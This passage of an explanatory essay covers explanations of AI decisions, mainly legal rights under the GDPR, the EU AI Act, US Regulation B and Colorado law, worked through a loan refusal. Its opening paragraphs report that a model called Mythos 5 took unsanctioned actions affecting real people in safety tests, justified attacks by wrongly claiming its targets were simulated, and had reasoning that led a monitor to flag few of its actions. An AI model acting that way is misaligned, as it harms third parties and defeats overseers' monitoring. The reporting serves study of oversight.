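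Stated reasons can also mislead an automated auditor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitoring system built on another Claude model, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences, much as the explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment had led people to accept wrong verdicts. For one of the other incidents, however, the monitor flagged nothing without the reasoning, because that was where the model had written about the harm it was causing.

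Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Experience with a kind of evidence doesn't make it accurate, and relying on it led to the mistake in July. Anthropic has better grounds for its confidence in comparisons such as the edited reruns, because a scoring error is likely to affect both sides.

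The public had two accounts of a further incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious but says it caused no real-world harm. Both statements can be true if the people affected suffered no lasting damage, but someone who read only the first would come away with a very different impression from someone who read only the second.

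Scientific American covered the incident in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. "Deception" could mean that a model deceives strangers, deceives its testers or writes reasons it does not hold. A record of its messages and actions could establish that it deceived strangers, but it is much harder to prove that it does not hold the reasons it wrote, and doing so may require evidence from inside the model.

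Some of AISI's own researchers recreated the test in simulation to examine the model's stated reasons (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

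Anyone outside these organisations has to rely on accounts from the company that built the model or the institute that ran the test. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its four incidents, to give it wide access to transcripts, and to let employees share confidential information with it. METR could use that access to choose its own transcripts and repeat the edited reruns, so the public would not have to rely on Anthropic's account of what influenced its models.

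## What the law requires an explanation to contain

METR can examine Anthropic's transcripts because Anthropic agreed to it. A rejected loan applicant has no such agreement with the lender, so he depends on what the law requires the lender to tell him. The main European and American legal texts mostly require the lender to disclose the facts about him that counted against him, and some also require it to explain the AI system's part in the decision. None requires a description of the system's activations, and none clearly requires the lender to defend its rules. Several of these rights apply only if the system had enough influence on the decision.

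### The GDPR and "the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for them. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene.

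Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible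 for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had complied.

CK challenged the city's decision, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers. The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal showed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

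The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A company must explain even a complex system. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. They also required the agency to explain why the actual profile differed from the result it had given her.

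The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a company can't satisfy Article 15 with a plausible account of a procedure it did not use. Showing the applicant all the arithmetic, as the bank did with Lucie, doesn't satisfy it either. Under the ruling, the company must give the reasons that produced the decision, described as facts about the person, but it doesn't have to show that those reasons are good. A lender that admits to counting job gaps against applicants has explained its principle without defending it. Malgieri's proposed duty to justify automated decisions would require that defence.

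A letter that met the standard would tell the courier that the model used his income, repayments and work history. It would say that the job gap made a recommendation to refuse much more likely, and that lower debts would have made almost no difference. The lender could not just forward the model's paragraph. The letter would also have to describe the "envisaged" consequences, for example that an officer reads the recommendation and may refuse the loan. These are the consequences the lender expects from such processing, so the wording does not clearly cover how the recommendation affected this particular officer.

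Because a person made the final decision, the courier would first have to show that Article 15(1)(h) applies. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. He could argue that the officer drew strongly on the recommendation, since she had been leaning towards approval. A record of when she changed her mind would support this argument better than anything the engineer could find inside the model. But *SCHUFA Holding* involved two companies, and a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to a lender's software and its own employee.

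A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases, but it did not require the agency to give CK everything on the expert's list. She has a right to a true explanation, but she may have to rely on the authority or the court to check that it is true.

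### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act of 2024, as currently published by the European Commission, a person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes those that assess people's creditworthiness.

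Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc questioned what the provision would add if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since confirmed that the GDPR does contain this right. Article 86 is therefore left mainly with cases like the courier's, in which a person decides with the help of a system, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated.

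Article 86 comes closest of all these texts to requiring an influence explanation. To describe the system's role fully, the lender would have to tell the courier that the recommendation appeared before the officer had finished his file, and that officers must give written reasons only when they depart from it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that what people learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge decisions effectively. The lender might prefer to write that "an AI system assisted our officer", but that would fail this test because it gives the courier no reason to ask for a new decision by someone who hasn't read the recommendation.

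The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. The phrase could cover the 40 per cent limit and the possibility of an exception, in which case the courier would receive part of a justification. It could also cover only the facts that counted against him.

It is unclear whether he could use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept that date for Article 86 but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the one that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody has the right yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

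A transitional rule probably favours the lender. Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system as well as those that build it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, but private lenders have no such deadline. If the lender's model was in use before December 2027, the courier may have no right under Article 86 until the design changes significantly. But companies often replace language models, and a court might treat a new model as a significant change.

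### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used language models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot simply write that an applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, but need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

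The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, used to publish guidance on how this applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were not accurate or specific.

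The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. The regulator's official statement that complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty is no longer in force, but a court could reach the same conclusion from the regulation itself.

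If the courier lived in the United States, the lender might give him a one-line reason. The sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment". The lender would be tempted to choose the first, which matches both its policy and the model's paragraph. When a person makes the decision, the commentary calls for the factors that person actually reviewed, and the officer did read the debt figure. But if the recommendation changed her mind, the job gap that produced it was a principal reason too, and an accurate notice would mention his employment history. Even then, "length of employment" would not tell him that the problem was a four-month gap two years ago.

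### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's broader 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The new law covers decisions on lending, jobs, housing, insurance and other important services from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date, and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start that day too.

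The law applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by recommending one. The lender might say that the officer would have refused the courier anyway. The courier would struggle to disprove this, since even a randomised experiment leaves a wide range of possibilities for a single refusal. The law allows the state's attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence, and the draft rules of October 2026 contain one. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and wants the attorney general to narrow it.

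Within 30 days of refusing the courier, a Colorado lender would have to send him a plain description of the decision and of the system's role in it. It would also have to explain how he can:

- find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- correct inaccurate data;
- ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

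The Colorado General Assembly did not require the lender to tell the courier which of his data mattered most. But the person who reconsiders the decision must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer could therefore learn about the job gap, while the courier might learn only that the system used his "employment history". For loans, federal law partly makes up for this, because he can also demand specific reasons under Regulation B. The lender may combine everything in one letter if the letter satisfies both laws.

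The table compares what the four texts require the lender to tell the applicant.

| Text | What produced the result | What justifies it | What the output did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to his data | Nothing beyond the criteria used | The significance and envisaged consequences for him |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | Possibly the lender's policy, as a main element | The system's role in the procedure |
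| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Nothing | Nothing |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | The types and sources of data, on request | Nothing | The system's role in the decision |

Other laws may still force the lender to justify its decisions. If the model turned down many more women than men because women more often have gaps between jobs, an applicant could bring a discrimination claim, and the lender might have to defend its use of job gaps in court. But she would first have to suspect discrimination, and she has little reason to if the lender's letter never mentions job gaps.

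### Grounds for a right to an explanation

Whether these texts ask for the right things depends on why anyone should have to explain a decision. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them and are hard to avoid. People need to know how an institution makes decisions in order to plan, and to recognise its mistakes in order to hold someone responsible. Vredenburgh concludes that they have a right to both causal and normative explanations.

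The courier would need both a causal explanation and a justification. The causal explanation would show him that paying down his debts wouldn't change the recommendation. To argue that a short, old job gap shouldn't count, he would also need to know why the lender thinks it should. On this view, most of the texts give him only half of what he needs. Lenders may object that applicants who know the rules will exploit them, for example by hiding a job gap. But a lender can check employment dates, and keeping the rule secret would also prevent honest applicants from disputing it.

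Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) derives the duty to explain from power over others rather than from the individual's interests. Lazar argues that people who use computational systems to exercise power over others need proper authority and must follow legitimate procedures, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those people meet both conditions. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the people they decide about. An accurate letter to the courier would not be enough, because it would not show how the lender treats everyone else. The argument is strongest for governments and very large companies. A small lender has little power over people who can easily borrow elsewhere, but that changes if most lenders use the same model.

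In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration as well as explanations. These duties concern both deciding for the right kind of reasons and having adequate grounds for the decision. A lender that relies on an opaque system may violate them, because nobody at the lender knows whether the system's recommendation reflects the considerations that ought to matter.

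This describes the courier's complaint well, because nobody decided whether his payment record justified an exception. A truthful letter would tell him about this failure but would not correct it. On this argument, he is owed a proper decision even if he never asks for an explanation. He may still need the letter to find out that nobody considered an exception.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

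All these arguments assume that the explanation is honest and complete enough to use. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues doubt that the law can count on this, because people who demand explanations by law usually have interests opposed to those of whoever provides them. A lender may gain from an explanation that discourages a complaint, whereas a developer gains nothing by misleading herself about her own model. Different explanation tools, or the same tool with different settings, give different accounts of the same decision. For a complex model there is often no agreed way to tell which account is correct, so the lender can choose the one that suits it.

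The loan model gives the lender plenty of choice. A popular tool called SHAP compares an applicant with someone else and divides the difference in their results among the facts that differ. For two facts, it averages the effect of each over both possible orders of changing them. In the reruns of the courier's file, the model recommended refusal 90 times in 100. It did so 88 times with lower debts, 20 times without the job gap, and 5 times with neither problem. If the lender compares him with an applicant who has neither problem, the contributions are

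job gap: ½ × [(88 − 5) + (90 − 20)] = 76.5

debts: ½ × [(20 − 5) + (90 − 88)] = 8.5

Together they account for the difference of 85 refusals, and the job gap accounts for nine-tenths of it. But the lender could compare him with an applicant who has the same job gap and lower debts. The debts then account for the entire difference of 2 refusals. The lender could truthfully write that, compared with applicants who have a similar work history, his debts were the only factor.

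*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the company to explain what it actually did, which rules out false explanations but may not rule out selective ones like this. The court's suggestion about varying the data also lets the lender choose what to disclose. If the model would have recommended approval for someone earning twice as much, the lender could tell the courier so and leave out the job gap. The lender could also have a language model write 50 explanations and send the one least likely to provoke a challenge.

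Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations from such tools are unsuited to the law's aims. They are right about cases in which the lender picks the method and nobody else can test the model. Their argument is weaker if a regulator sets the method in advance. The regulator could require every lender to change each important fact in the applicant's file, one at a time and in pairs, and report all the results. The lender would still have some freedom to decide what counts as one fact, but it could no longer choose the comparison after seeing the results.

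### Audits, logs and challenges

A fixed method works only if someone can check that the lender followed it. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs, so it could rerun the courier's file or appoint an auditor to do it. The courier would not have to understand the model or see the lender's secrets. Auditors can also detect faults that no single applicant could, such as a rule about job gaps that affects one group much more than another.

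An auditor cannot test whether the final letter is true if the lender logs nothing else. For the auditor to rerun the courier's case, the lender would have to keep his file as the model read it, the model's version and settings, the lender's instructions and the full output. To find out how the recommendation affected the officer, the auditor would also want to know when it appeared and whether she had already entered a provisional decision.

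Colorado law requires lenders to keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the law. These "may include" version identifiers, but the law does not expressly mention the applicant's file or the model's instructions. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed this rule to December 2027.

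Even a well-documented mistake helps the courier only if somebody has to correct it. Colorado's definition of human review requires a reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The lender could meet this standard by having a second officer read the file and record a view before she sees the recommendation. If the lender refused to review the case, the courier could not sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. For most violations that can be put right, lenders will have 60 days to do so before the attorney general can act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming the state's legal department would need two-fifths of an extra full-time post. Crenshaw reports that the department intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while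 companies adapt.

European applicants have stronger rights, but enforcing them can be slow. CK, whose case concerned a contract worth 10 euros a month, obtained her final ruling in October 2019. More than five years later, the case was going back to a court in Vienna, which still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

The right to correct data also depends on knowing what influenced the decision. If the courier's file includes a debt he has cleared, correcting it could bring him under the 40 per cent limit and remove the lender's stated reason for refusing him. But the model would still recommend refusal in almost nine runs out of ten because of the job gap. If the lender only reran the corrected file, it would probably refuse him again. A reviewer who knew about the gap's effect could ask whether four months without work, two years ago, is any reason to refuse him.
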